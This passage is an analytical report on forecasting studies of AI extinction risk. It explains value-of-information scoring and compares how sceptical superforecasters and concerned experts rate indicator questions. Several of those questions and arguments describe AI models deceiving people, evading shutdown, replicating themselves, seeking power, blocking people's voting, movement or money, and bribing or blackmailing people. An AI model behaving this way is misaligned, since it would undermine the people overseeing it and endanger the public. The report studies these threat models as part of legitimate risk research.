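P(U|not c) = (0.001 − 0.005 × 0.10) / 0.995 ≈ 0.0005, or 0.05%

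The rest of the calculation is as follows.

| | KL divergence (bits) | Probability | Contribution to VOI (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes: 0.1% rises to 10% | 0.529 | 0.005 | 0.00264 |
| No: 0.1% falls to 0.05% | 0.00022 | 0.995 | 0.00022 |
| Total VOI | | | 0.00286 |

The entropy of a 0.1% forecast is 0.0114 bits, so POM VOI is 0.00286 / 0.0114, or about 25%. The score is this high because half of the respondent's total risk lies in worlds where the event happens.

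The 25% is the expected reduction in uncertainty, averaged over both answers, so a particular answer could still increase uncertainty. A yes would make this respondent much less certain, raising their probability from 0.1% to 10% and the entropy from 0.011 to 0.47 bits. Dai and colleagues prove that the expected KL divergence equals the expected fall in entropy. McCaslin and colleagues mistakenly write in a footnote that the two are equal for a yes answer alone, but this doesn't affect their scores.

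The same person had answered the same question about two months earlier, in the one-minute screening round, and those numbers gave a POM VOI of 1.8%. Since the group had only eight members, the later score of 25% alone accounts for about 3.1 of the 3.55 percentage points in the group's average for the question. The researchers still reported means, because one odd answer in a small group may represent a real minority in a larger one. That argument is reasonable if the person's opinion is stable, but it's hard to make when their score rose from 1.8% to 25% between surveys.

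At the screening stage, by contrast, the researchers had ranked the superforecasters' answers by the median, which ignores outliers. One of the interview questions they dropped at that stage was about AI accidentally killing more than a million people and the world responding badly. When they brought it back for the follow-up, it got the highest mean score of all, again because of a single respondent.

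### Why dramatic events can score low

The next table shows how the score depends on the three forecasts. P(U) is 0.1% in every row. The first row comes from the respondent above, the second comes from Karger's interview example about AI models that evade attempts to switch them off, and the rest are invented.

| Event | P(c) | P(U\|c) | Relative risk | POM VOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI blocks voting, movement or money | 0.5% | 10% | 100 | 25% |
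| Evaluator finds AI can evade shutdown | 1% | 1% | 10 | 1.8% |
| Moderately likely warning sign | 10% | 0.5% | 5 | 6.5% |
| Dramatic but nearly impossible | 0.001% | 50% | 500 | 0.3% |
| Likely but uninformative | 50% | 0.11% | 1.1 | 0.06% |

The nearly impossible event scores low because the forecaster gives it a chance of one in 100,000, so she will almost certainly learn that it did not happen, which she already expected. The likely event scores low because neither answer would change her forecast much, even though the answer is very uncertain. Ranking questions by relative risk would put the nearly impossible event first by a wide margin. Dai and colleagues credit an earlier paper by Rosenberg, Karger and others with the same objection to likelihood ratios, which also ignore how likely the event is.

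FRI's measure of value of information does not account for actions. Decision theorists usually use the term to mean the extent to which information improves a decision, which is how the EA Forum's *value of information* entry defines it. In that sense, a question has no value if every answer would lead to the same action, however much the answer changed anyone's beliefs. A question about whether AI will have killed a million people by 2050 can score very well on FRI's measure, but a government would want to know about the danger much sooner.

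### Value of discrimination

VOI applies to one person at a time. To find out whether an answer would bring two people closer together, McCaslin and colleagues use the value of discrimination (VOD). They measure the current disagreement by the KL divergence between the two people's forecasts, counted in both directions because nobody knows who is right. They do the same for the forecasts the two would hold after a yes and after a no. VOD is the current disagreement minus the disagreement they should expect once they know the answer:

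VOD = D(U) − [P*(c) × D(U|c) + (1 − P*(c)) × D(U|not c)]

Here D is the disagreement, and P*(c) is a compromise between the two people's estimates of P(c). To calculate it, the researchers take the geometric mean of the two people's odds. If Clara thinks c is 80% likely (odds of 4 to 1) and David thinks it is 10% likely (odds of 1 to 9), the compromise is odds of 2 to 3, or 40%.

Suppose Clara and David agree that the risk is 20% if c happens and 1% if it doesn't. Clara's overall forecast is 16.2% and David's is 2.9% only because they disagree about how likely c is. Once they know whether c happened, their forecasts match, so VOD is as large as it can be.

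A question can also have a negative VOD. Suppose both now think c is 50% likely. Clara puts the risk at 38% if c happens and 2% if it doesn't, while David puts it at 1% and 3%, perhaps because he thinks c would frighten governments into acting. Their overall forecasts are 20% and 2%. A no would make their forecasts nearly equal, but a yes would widen the gap so much that their expected disagreement is about 69% larger than their current disagreement. The question is very informative for Clara, but its answer will probably not resolve their disagreement.

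In this study, the researchers used VOD mostly to choose questions for the main survey. They compared each superforecaster with each of the five stand-ins for the experts, so those VOD scores depend on how well the stand-ins guessed.

### Were the questions better than ordinary ones?

The process took a lot of work, so the researchers checked whether it produced better questions than existing ones. They chose ten AI questions, mainly by number of participants, from the websites Metaculus, where users submit forecasts, and Manifold, where they bet on outcomes. The superforecasters rated these in the same way as 13 of the interview questions. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten website questions.

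Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative (p = .025). Among those resolving later, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .10).

The 2030 result doesn't depend entirely on the respondent with the 25% score. The published averages for each question give a ratio of about ten, slightly above the reported nine, and removing that one answer reduces it to about six and a half. But the comparison is less fair than it looks, because the researchers paid experts to look for informative questions and then picked most of the finalists by their screening scores, whereas nobody chose the popular questions for their relevance to extinction. Popular questions are often just fun to forecast, and one of the ten is whether robots will meet the goal of the RoboCup football competition by 2050.

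The researchers drew two of the interview questions at random from those that did badly in the screening. The superforecasters gave them 0.02% and 0.26%, about the same as the website questions, so interview questions may do no better than website questions without that selection. A fairer test would screen a large number of website questions in the same way and compare the best of each set. However, the screening may not have helped much with the 2030 questions, since individual superforecasters' quick VOI scores for them barely correlated with their later scores (0.03).

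The result also applies only to sceptical superforecasters. Experts rated only two of the website questions. One of these, on whether machines will match human intelligence by 2040, scored 4.19% among experts, higher than most of the interview questions they saw.

The scores also record how much people expect to change their minds, which they may misjudge. McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking the participants again once the first questions resolve in 2030, to see whether they update as they said they would.

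Dai and colleagues, who include Karger, measured actual changes of belief sooner by using market prices instead of people's predictions of how their own beliefs would change. Eight language models each wrote one indicator question for each of 293 Polymarket questions, most of them about current events, and the researchers measured how far the market price moved when the indicator question was answered. The best model's questions coincided with an average move of 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 bits at a random moment. The largest move in each period averaged 0.129 bits. Only three of the eight models did significantly better than random timing.

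McCaslin and colleagues hoped that language models might make their method cheaper. These results are not very encouraging, although the test had to leave out the newest models because their training data might have included the answers. Unrelated news can also move prices. The Polymarket questions had all been settled by March 2026, so success on them would not show that a model can find good early signs of extinction decades ahead.

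## Which technical and institutional events moved forecasters most

Of the people who rated McCaslin and colleagues' indicator questions, the worried experts expected to learn most from questions about alignment, while the sceptical superforecasters expected to learn most from questions about AI doing large-scale harm. Neither group expected to learn much from questions about institutions alone. Very few people produced these ratings, and parts of the pattern change under a different scoring method.

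### The ratings

The table gives three averages for each group: POM VOI (the share of a forecaster's uncertainty about extinction from AI by 2100 that the answer should remove), the chance P(c) that the event happens, and the relative risk of extinction if it does. Most of the answers date from July 2023, when the mean probability of extinction, P(U), was 16.8% among the experts and 0.25% among the superforecasters. A dash means McCaslin and colleagues report no figure, usually because the experts never saw the question.

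| Type | Event | Experts: POM VOI | P(c) | Relative risk | Superforecasters: POM VOI | P(c) | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | No aligned AGI by 2070 | 14.71% | 46% | 1.5 | 0.37% | 34% | 0.8 |
| Technical | Developers shut down a power-seeking AI by 2050 | 3.00% | 54% | 1.4 | 1.59% | 38% | 2.4 |
| Technical | A leading lab's AI behaves deceptively by 2030 | 0.85% | 66% | 1.1 | 0.98% | 32% | 3.2 |
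| Technical | OpenAI announces by mid-2027 that it has solved superintelligence alignment | – | – | – | 0.28% | – | – |
| Institutional | Failing institutions by 2050 | 0.25% | 43% | 0.9 | 0.26% | 31% | 1.0 |
| Institutional | AI arms race with no clear winner by 2030 | 0.37% | 38% | 1.1 | 0.26% | 39% | 1.0 |
| Institutional | AI involved in nuclear weapons control by 2030 | – | – | – | 0.68% | 18% | 1.5 |
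| Institutional | Legal limits on computing power in the US by 2050 | – | – | – | 0.13% | – | – |
| Institutional | US public fears AI more than climate change by 2028 | – | – | – | 0.12% | – | – |
| Mixed | High AI investment, alignment judged hard, little political attention, by 2070 | 10.19% | 19% | 4.2 | 0.54% | 38% | 1.3 |
| Mixed | Administrative disempowerment (AI blocks voting, movement or money) by 2030 | 1.26% | 37% | 1.9 | 3.55% | 16% | 13 |
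| Mixed | AI kills over a million people by 2050 and the response is ineffectual | – | – | – | 6.34% | 6% | 23 |
| Other | Machines match human intelligence by 2040 | 4.19% | 60% | 1.4 | 0.14% | 53% | 1.0 |
| Other | AI does executives' jobs, or research productivity soars, by 2050 | 1.12% | 46% | 1.2 | 0.26% | 21% | 1.3 |
| Other | AI buys goods and services on its own by 2030 | 0.98% | 54% | 1.6 | 0.02% | 35% | 1.0 |
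| Other | Deep-learning revenue doubles every two years to 2030 | 0.64% | 17% | 1.2 | 1.68% | 33% | 2.5 |
| Other | Extinction-level pathogens judged feasible by 2030 | 0.18% | 25% | 0.8 | 1.37% | 39% | 1.9 |
| Other | AI passes a long, formal Turing test before 2030 | 0.15% | 57% | 0.8 | 0.27% | 43% | 1.1 |

The study did not sort its questions into technical and institutional ones, and some of these labels are debatable. Administrative disempowerment, for example, could mean that an AI has escaped human control or that a government is using AI against its own citizens. The "other" questions are mostly about AI's capabilities and revenue, which are weak evidence of whether it is aligned or well governed.

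Each figure is a separate average of individual answers, so the mean POM VOI can't be calculated from the other columns. For "no aligned AGI", calculating POM VOI from the experts' average answers gives about 5%, whereas their mean score was 14.71%. For the question about high investment and hard alignment, the same calculation gives over 40% instead of 10.19%.

### What the experts learned from alignment

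In the interviews, 15 of the 21 experts named something directly about alignment as one of the best warning signs, and 10 named concrete harms.

"No aligned AGI by 2070" scored well despite a relative risk of only 1.5 because the experts thought it nearly as likely as not, and they expected either outcome to change their forecasts. As a rough guide, a forecaster with their average numbers would go from 16.8% to about 25% if nobody had built an aligned AGI by 2070, and to about 10% if somebody had. The experts thought the event in the high-investment question was fairly unlikely, but that question got its score because the event would have raised their forecasts a great deal.

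Some of the 14.71% may come from overlap between the question and the outcome. If a misaligned AI killed everyone in 2050, probably nobody would have built an aligned AGI before then, so the indicator event would have occurred too. A forecaster who expects catastrophe before 2070 will therefore see a strong connection between the two, but some of that connection exists only because the same catastrophe counts toward both questions, and that part would not give anyone a warning.

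The experts also gave higher scores to questions with later dates, with an average POM VOI of 5.9% for those running past 2030 and only 0.63% for the 2030 questions. This is one of the firmer results in the study (p = .043), and it holds when any one question or respondent is removed. All four of the experts' highest-scoring questions run to 2040 or later. The only alignment question due by 2030, on deceptive behaviour, scored 0.85%, apparently because the experts already expected to see deception and would hardly have raised their estimates if they did. It is therefore hard to tell how much the experts' preference for alignment questions reflects the subject and how much it reflects the later dates.

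McCaslin and colleagues suggest that governments that mainly track AI capabilities and investment may be overvaluing those signals. The ratings only partly support this. The experts learned little from deep-learning revenue, but they gave their third-highest score to a capability question, whether machines would match human intelligence.

The superforecasters reacted very differently to that question. They gave machines a 53% chance of matching human intelligence by 2040, not far below the experts' 60%, but on average they said this would not change their risk estimate. This fits the 2022 tournament, where superforecasters remained much less worried than AI experts even when told to assume AGI.

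### Why "no aligned AGI" reassured the superforecasters

The experts treated the lack of an aligned AGI as bad news, but it lowered the superforecasters' average estimate to 0.8 times its starting value. No other event in the study lowered that average.

McCaslin and colleagues think the superforecasters may have taken the absence of an aligned AGI as a sign that there would be no AGI at all. The question resolves yes both if researchers build an AGI but fail to align it, which would raise the risk, and if nobody builds one, which would lower it.

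Here is an invented forecaster whose numbers match the group's averages.

| World in 2070 | Chance | Risk of extinction from AI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| No AGI | 24% | 0.05% |
| AGI, but none aligned | 10% | 0.56% |
| At least one aligned AGI | 66% | 0.28% |

Her overall risk is 0.25%. If she learns that there is no aligned AGI, she is left with the first two worlds, and her estimate becomes

(0.24 × 0.05% + 0.10 × 0.56%) / 0.34 = 0.20%

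which is 0.8 times where she started. But if she learned that AGI existed and none of it was aligned, her estimate would more than double, to 0.56%. (The third world is riskier than the first because a world with one aligned system may contain others that are not.)

The superforecasters could have arrived at 0.37% even if they thought alignment was important. This forecaster cares about it, but a yes would barely change her estimate of the risk. It could mean that AGI does not exist, which lowers the risk, or that AGI exists and is misaligned, which raises it, and the two effects nearly cancel. The experts probably considered the same two possibilities but weighted them differently. In the interviews, people who put the risk high also tended to expect advanced AI soon, and someone confident that AGI will exist by 2070 will take "no aligned AGI" to mean that it exists and is misaligned.

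Another sign that the superforecasters cared less about alignment is that a question on whether OpenAI would announce it had solved the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence scored only 0.28%. That was still the highest score among the popular website questions, most of which they found close to worthless. One explanation McCaslin and colleagues offer, drawing on another of their projects, is that sceptics tend to see alignment as an ordinary engineering problem that people will solve when they need to. A solution would not surprise someone who believes that. But a company's announcement is also weak evidence that it has solved the problem, so even a forecaster who thought alignment was the whole problem might give this question a low score.

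### Large-scale harm, and the people behind the averages

The superforecasters gave their two highest average scores to AI killing over a million people, met with an ineffectual response (6.34%), and to administrative disempowerment (3.55%). Both averages depend on one respondent.

On the administrative disempowerment question, one superforecaster would have made a hundredfold update if the event occurred, but gave it only a 0.5% chance. The other seven gave it 18% on average, and their mean relative risk was about 1. Three of those seven would not have changed their forecasts and one would have lowered theirs, so most of this group did not regard the event as much of a warning. Without the hundredfold update, the question's POM VOI would fall to about 0.5%, fifth among the eight questions due by 2030.

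The score for a million deaths is a little more trustworthy than the score for administrative disempowerment, because at least one forecaster seems to hold the view behind it steadily. It was 6.82% in the one-minute screening round and 6.34% in the later survey, each time because of one outlier. But the question got a high score by describing an event that the group thought only 6% likely.

The superforecasters agreed more widely on other questions. Most of them found the question about extinction-level pathogens at least somewhat informative, and nobody gave it more than 5.2%. It is about whether such pathogens could be made cheaply, so it requires no harm and no guess about anyone's motives. They also agreed fairly well on the shutdown of a power-seeking AI, which need not involve any deaths either. The superforecasters therefore seem to have responded to signs that an AI, or somebody using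 one, could kill people or resist control, whether or not it had done so, which makes it only roughly true that they learn from concrete harm.

The experts' rating of administrative disempowerment depended less on a single expert. One of the five gave it a 5% chance and a relative risk of 3, but the others generally rated it well too. On average, it nearly doubled their estimates.

Will Aldred, commenting on the summary that McCaslin and colleagues posted online, was surprised that a warning shot would make experts so much more worried. He agreed that it would probably reveal a more dangerous world, but thought it might also frighten politicians and AI companies into acting, and it was not obvious to him which effect was larger. He added that the most dangerous systems might be good at avoiding warning shots, which would make seeing one weaker evidence of danger.

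Avital Morris, who co-wrote the study, replied that the sample was small and that this kind of warning shot might not provoke a useful response, or might be especially hard to recover from. In a separate study with many similar participants, the worried ones said that warning shots that caused many deaths or great damage would lower their estimates, mostly for the reason Aldred gave.

The question about a million deaths removes this ambiguity because it resolves yes only if the response also fails. A yes would therefore show both that AI is dangerous and that governments did not learn from the disaster. This makes the event much more alarming, but it also means nobody knows how the superforecasters would have reacted to the deaths alone.

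### Why institutional questions scored so low

None of the five institutional questions reached 0.7% with either group, but they were poor tests of how much forecasters think institutions matter.

The failing-institutions question could resolve yes if rich Americans gave much less to charity, corruption rose sharply in the US or Europe, or autocracy spread. None of these has much to do with AI. The researchers had drawn this question and one other at random from those that did badly in the screening. Both groups gave it low scores, which means that general social decline is a weak sign of AI risk.

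The arms-race question would resolve yes if private investment in AI was very high while the two largest technology companies were of similar size. An ordinary boom could meet these conditions without the hostility between countries that people worry about. Both groups thought the event would leave the risk about the same.

The superforecasters rated a question, taken from a forecasting website, about whether any federal, state or local government in the US will legally cap how much computing power a person or company may have. Laws that regulate AI in other ways do not count. The score of 0.13% is therefore weak evidence of how the same people would rate a strict licensing regime for AI developers, let alone an international one.

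The interviews produced a better question about strong governance. One expert suggested that a major AI disaster might lead the US, China and others to coordinate closely on alignment, and the researchers turned this into a question about an international body that verifies compliance with AI standards. That question was not in the main survey, so neither group rated it carefully. Every institutional question in the main survey was about things getting worse, and no expert rated any question about a new law or treaty.

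Two of the highest-scoring questions included institutional failure, but only in combination with something else. The experts' second-highest question combined political inattention with heavy spending and an expert judgment that alignment is hard. Because the whole question received a single rating, we can't tell how much the inattention mattered. The experts might have been just as alarmed to learn that alignment was hard while politicians were doing their best.

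### How firm the ranking is

Across the 13 questions that both experts and superforecasters rated, the two groups' rankings by POM VOI are almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of about 0.04. This could mean that the groups think about AI risk in completely different ways, or that both rankings are mostly noise.

The differences between the questions' scores could be noise. McCaslin and colleagues compared the scores pair by pair within each group and found no significant differences after correcting for the number of comparisons. The comparison closest to significance (p = .638) was between the experts' scores for "no aligned AGI" (14.71%) and failing institutions (0.25%), a nearly sixtyfold difference. With so few people, such a test could miss even a large real difference, so the result does not show that the questions were equally informative, but their exact order is unreliable.

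Each expert rated only a few of the questions, so a question could rank high in the experts' list just because it happened to go to people who give high scores to everything. To allow for this, the researchers also measured how far each score lay above or below the same respondent's average, in standard deviations. The table shows how this changes some of the ranks among the 13 shared questions.

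| Event | Experts: rank by POM VOI | Experts: adjusted rank | Superforecasters: rank by POM VOI | Superforecasters: adjusted rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aligned AGI | 1 | 3 | 7 | 9 |
| High investment, hard alignment, little political attention | 2 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Power-seeking AI shut down | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Administrative disempowerment | 5 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

After the adjustment, the question about high investment and hard alignment falls from second to eighth among the experts and rises from sixth to second among the superforecasters. One or two people probably account for much of its 10.19% average among the experts. The superforecasters found it more informative than most of the questions they saw, though not very informative in absolute terms, which counts against the claim that only the experts learn from questions about alignment. "No aligned AGI" still divides the groups, but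 partly because it is unclear whether the question assumes that AGI exists.

The power-seeking question performed most consistently, ranking in the top four for both groups on either measure. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the superforecasters, it was also the most robust of the later questions, outscoring the others 87% of the time.

Administrative disempowerment won 83% of its comparisons with other 2030 questions among superforecasters in the same test. The test can show that a ranking is fragile, but it offers little protection against a single extreme answer. Resampling usually draws people at random with replacement, so if eight are drawn from a group of eight, any given person appears in about 66% of the samples. The respondent with the hundredfold update would therefore be in most of the samples, and that one answer could make the question win nearly every time it was included.

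The choice of questions for the experts was also shaky. The question about AI buying goods on its own was the other one drawn at random from those that did badly in the screening, yet the experts gave it the second-highest score of the seven 2030 questions they rated. Some of the questions the researchers discarded might have done better than the ones they kept.

A further complication is that the forecasters' starting points changed. When seven of the superforecasters answered a follow-up survey on combinations of events in early 2024, their average P(U) was 0.94%, up from 0.25% for the full group in July 2023. Two people caused the rise, one going from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. The researchers don't know whether news or the exercise itself changed their minds. Both roughly quadrupled their estimates although none of the survey's four indicator events had been declared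 to have happened. The group had expected a smaller increase than that from every event except the two it ranked highest.

None of the 13 shared questions would have brought the two groups' averages close together, whichever way it turned out. Multiplying each group's average by its mean relative risk, as the researchers do in their diagram for the experts, gives about 3% for the superforecasters and about 32% for the experts if administrative disempowerment occurs. The 3% is on the high side because one superforecaster's large update raised the group's mean relative risk.

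More forecasters would help settle the ranking. In August 2024 McCaslin and colleagues posted the ultimate question and four of the best indicators on Metaculus and Manifold, but few people answered. Metaculus' *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down due to exhibiting power-seeking behavior?* stood at 70% that October, well above the forecasts of both groups in the study, but with only 12 forecasters. Manifold's *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* had five traders in December 2025. The market on the risk of extinction given each indicator, Manifold's *Conditional on the following events*, had two traders as of May 2026, while every question in the original survey was rated by more than two experts.

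## The adversarial collaboration on AI risk

The superforecasters who rated McCaslin and colleagues' questions had just spent April and May 2023 debating AI risk with people far more worried about it. FRI ran the debate as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why and to agree on what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 22 participants hardly changed their forecasts. At the end, the median forecast of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20% in the concerned group and 0.12% in the sceptical group. A peer-reviewed account, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

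The adversarial collaboration defined an existential catastrophe as either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or world output below $1 trillion a year. An AI takeover that left most people alive and the economy running would not count.

### Who took part

The 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, came from the 2022 tournament. All had put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%, and their explanations had impressed the organisers or other participants.

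FRI recruited the 11 concerned participants from AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, starting with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. FRI expected all 11 to put the risk above 10%, though one started at 4%. Both groups were handpicked, so their medians are weak evidence of what superforecasters or AI researchers in general think.

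Critics of the tournament complained that participants barely engaged with each other and that the superforecasters had never heard the best arguments. This time the sceptics first read *Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky about how AI could transform the world. Most of them also attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and ARIA, a British government research agency. Participants argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each had a call with a member of the other group to summarise each other's views and look for questions that might settle the disagreement.

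The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Karger's figure of 50 to 100 hours therefore fits the sceptics better than the concerned participants.

### How far they moved

| Risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
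| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |

Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. But three of the six said this was because governments and the public were starting to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4's release. One of these three went from 60% to 30%, accounting for about three fifths of the fall in the group's mean. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, one now thought an AI takeover more likely relative to a catastrophe, and one gave no reason. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one more corrected a typo. The other side's arguments therefore seem to explain little of the small convergence between the groups.

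Adversarial collaborations in other fields do not reliably change minds either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in them, about 34% said that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said that no one's had, and 41% said it was complicated.

Misunderstanding probably wasn't the main obstacle to agreement. In a final survey, participants listed the three best arguments on each side, and the two groups' lists matched fairly well. Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence in one place and strong evidence in another. "Moderate" seems closer, because they judged the match themselves and never asked participants whether the other side had understood them. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's EA Forum post noticed that the sceptics had left out the first argument on the concerned group's own list, that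 human survival requires many things to go right.

### The search for a question that would narrow the gap

Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas for indicator questions. Every two weeks the researchers picked about 11, quickly turned them into forecasting questions and asked everyone to spend ten minutes on each. They wrote more careful versions of the most promising questions and asked for about an hour on each. There were 33 quick questions and four longer ones in total, and all but one ran to 2030.

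For each question, participants estimated the chance of the event and the chance of catastrophe if the event happened. The researchers then used all 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant to calculate the question's value of discrimination, which is how much the answer should reduce a pair's disagreement.

The best question was whether ARC Evals or a similar project would conclude by 31 December 2030 that state-of-the-art models can "devise effective strategies for autonomous replication", "effectively acquire resources" and "successfully evade being deactivated when operating 'in the wild'". ARC Evals, since renamed METR, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In its quick or its longer form, this was the best 2030 question for 49 of the 121 pairs, compared with seven for the runner-up.

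Even so, the researchers expected it to close only about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point out of 20. They illustrate this with the median pair, whom they call Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the finding | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk if evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
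| Risk if they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

A yes would push the two further apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. The gap narrows only after a no. Using a compromise probability of 22% for the finding, the expected gap is

0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7

which is one point less than the gap today. (Rosenberg and colleagues give 21.48, apparently because they calculated a 5.35% reduction in KL divergence and then applied that percentage to the gap in points.)

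Even this one point depends on giving Blake's opinion some weight. If Yael's 31.5% is the right chance of a yes, the expected gap stays at 22.7, because a consistent forecaster cannot expect her own forecast to fall on average. The expected gap narrows only if she is overestimating the chance that evaluators will find these abilities.

Any such question could have only a limited effect, because the sceptics' initial estimates were too low for them to expect large updates, and seven years is a small part of the period to 2100. The researchers also asked about one event at a time, and several surprises together might have a much larger effect. But the answers suggest that the groups disagree less about what will happen by 2030 than about what those events would mean for the risk. If evaluators reported that AI could copy itself, gather resources and evade shutdown, the median sceptic would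 put the risk at 1% and the median concerned participant at 25%.

Some of that difference may have arisen because participants imagined different events. One sceptic thought a yes might mean that models had these abilities "only barely". A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's LessWrong post argued that one of the detailed criteria would be far harder to meet than the rest for a large model that needs specialised hardware, because the work would take a team of human engineers. Some concerned participants thought a yes would be reassuring, because it would show that evaluators were catching dangerous systems in time.

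None of the questions had reached its deadline by October 2026. A question can resolve yes early, but the ARC Evals question cannot resolve no until the end of 2030, and the disagreement between a pair like Blake and Yael would narrow only if it resolves no.

### Which questions mattered to whom

The next table gives group medians for some of the main 2030 questions. POM VOI is again the share of a forecaster's uncertainty that learning the answer should remove. The starting medians were 25% for the concerned group and 0.1% for the sceptics.

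| Event by 2030 | Concerned: POM VOI | P(c) | Risk if it happens | Sceptics: POM VOI | P(c) | Risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 2.43% | 20% | 6% | 0.00% | 3% | 0.10% |
| Major powers at war for a year | 2.04% | 11.5% | 40% | 0.00% | 2% | 0.20% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 1.51% | 5% | 2% | 0.01% | 5% | 0.10% |
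| Evaluators find AI can replicate and evade shutdown | 1.35% | 25% | 25% | 0.90% | 1% | 1% |
| International AI safety body includes the US and China | 0.71% | 25% | 17% | 0.03% | 15% | 0.10% |
| Median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 0.43% | 30% | 28% | 1.15% | 5% | 1% |
| Developers shut down a power-seeking AI | 0.38% | 30% | 30% | 0.04% | 5% | 0.20% |
| AI swings a democratic election on its own | 0.09% | 2% | 20% | 0.03% | 0.3% | 1% |
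| Superforecasters expect technology able to cause extinction by 2100 | 0.00% | 40% | 25% | 0.45% | 20% | 0.75% |
| US requires testing before AI is deployed | 0.00% | 80% | 21% | 0.00% | 10% | 0.10% |

The concerned group expected to learn most from alignment and from the people who study it. Both groups gave a theoretical solution to alignment a 5% chance. Such a solution would cut the concerned group's median forecast from 25% to 2%, while the sceptics said it would make no difference to theirs. The sceptics cared more about whether anyone could build technology capable of killing everyone, which many of them doubted, and about demonstrations that AI systems seek power and do harm.

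Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the two groups' top questions do not overlap, except that each group would be most swayed if its own kind of expert changed their minds. But they ranked the questions by absolute VOI. The evaluators' question comes second for the sceptics and fifth for the concerned when ranked by POM VOI, so the groups share at least one important uncertainty.

The question about alignment researchers would widen the median pair's disagreement by about 10%. The forecast of Riley, the pair's concerned member, would drop from 30% to 15% if the researchers became less worried and rise to 33.8% if they did not. The sceptic, Claire, would stay at one in a billion either way. Claire thinks the researchers are very unlikely to change their minds, so the compromise probability puts most of the weight on the answer that makes Riley more worried. In general, a question tends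 to narrow the gap when the concerned expect bad news that the sceptics doubt will come, and to widen it when the concerned hope for good news that the sceptics doubt will come.

The concerned group put the chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070 at 43%, while the sceptics put it at 2%. Every sceptic gave a lower figure than every concerned participant. Even within the groups, people disagreed about what such growth would mean for AI risk. Ten of the 22 participants thought it would be a bad sign, eight thought it would be a good sign, and four saw no connection. Those who thought it would be a good sign argued that people would have to control powerful AI quite well to get that much growth out of it.

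These answers can be unreliable. In the ten-minute round, the concerned said that two incidents in which AI killed large and increasing numbers of people would raise their median to 37%. When they spent about an hour on the question, they said the same incidents would lower their median to 17%, with individual answers ranging from 6% to 90%. The concerned also often said that particular policies would hardly change their forecasts, but three of them cut their estimates during the project because politicians had begun to pay attention.

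### Engineering, adaptation and the replies

Many of the sceptics treated alignment as an ordinary engineering problem that people would handle through testing, restrictions and gradual improvement. One complained that AI experts underrate very good but imperfect guardrails. Another argued that AI systems short of superintelligence would be bad enough at deceiving people to be easy to catch, and that deception uses up resources, so honest systems would tend to perform better. One expected a vastly superintelligent AI to take power, but thought it would have absorbed reasonably humane values from human data and earlier AI systems.

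The concerned replied that a system can copy human behaviour without copying whatever produces it in humans. A person can predict what an animal will do without thinking like one, and a model trained on human data might likewise behave well in familiar situations and very differently in new ones. They also said that limiting one system's goals doesn't help if somebody later builds a system without such limits, unless the first system can stop the second. They added that many competent people had already worked on alignment with little progress.

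The sceptics also trusted society to adapt. They expected companies to take a long time to adopt AI, robots to lag behind software, and some important tasks to need humans for decades, as has happened with driving. They thought people would notice and react if AI became threatening. The median sceptic gave a 20.4% chance that by 2100 powerful AI would have been developed but not widely deployed, because of cost, a collective decision or some other reason, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

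The concerned participants answered that competition between companies and countries rewards haste, and that leading laboratories were already neglecting simple safety measures. They also argued that an AI would not need robots, since it could work through computer systems or bribe and blackmail people into acting for it. Once AI matched human researchers, it would speed up AI research, leaving much less time to react.

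The sceptics said that humanity would die out only if a long series of things went wrong, and the concerned said it would survive only if a long series went right. Multiplying the probabilities gives a small number in either case, so forecasters who argue this way mostly end up favouring the outcome they already took to be the default.

One EA Forum commenter went further against the concerned group, writing that if a long argument fails to persuade intelligent people chosen for their forecasting record, that is a strong sign that the argument isn't good enough. Their failure to be persuaded carries less weight than it would if they had a record on similar questions. Their record is on short-run questions, and in the tournament, accuracy on those had almost no relation to people's estimates of long-run risk.

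### A thousand years of risk

At one participant's suggestion, the researchers also asked about a wider range of bad outcomes over a much longer period. These included AI causing human extinction, killing half the population, and reducing average human well-being to below 4 out of 10.

| When at least one of these first happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
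| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Never in that time | 60% | 70% |

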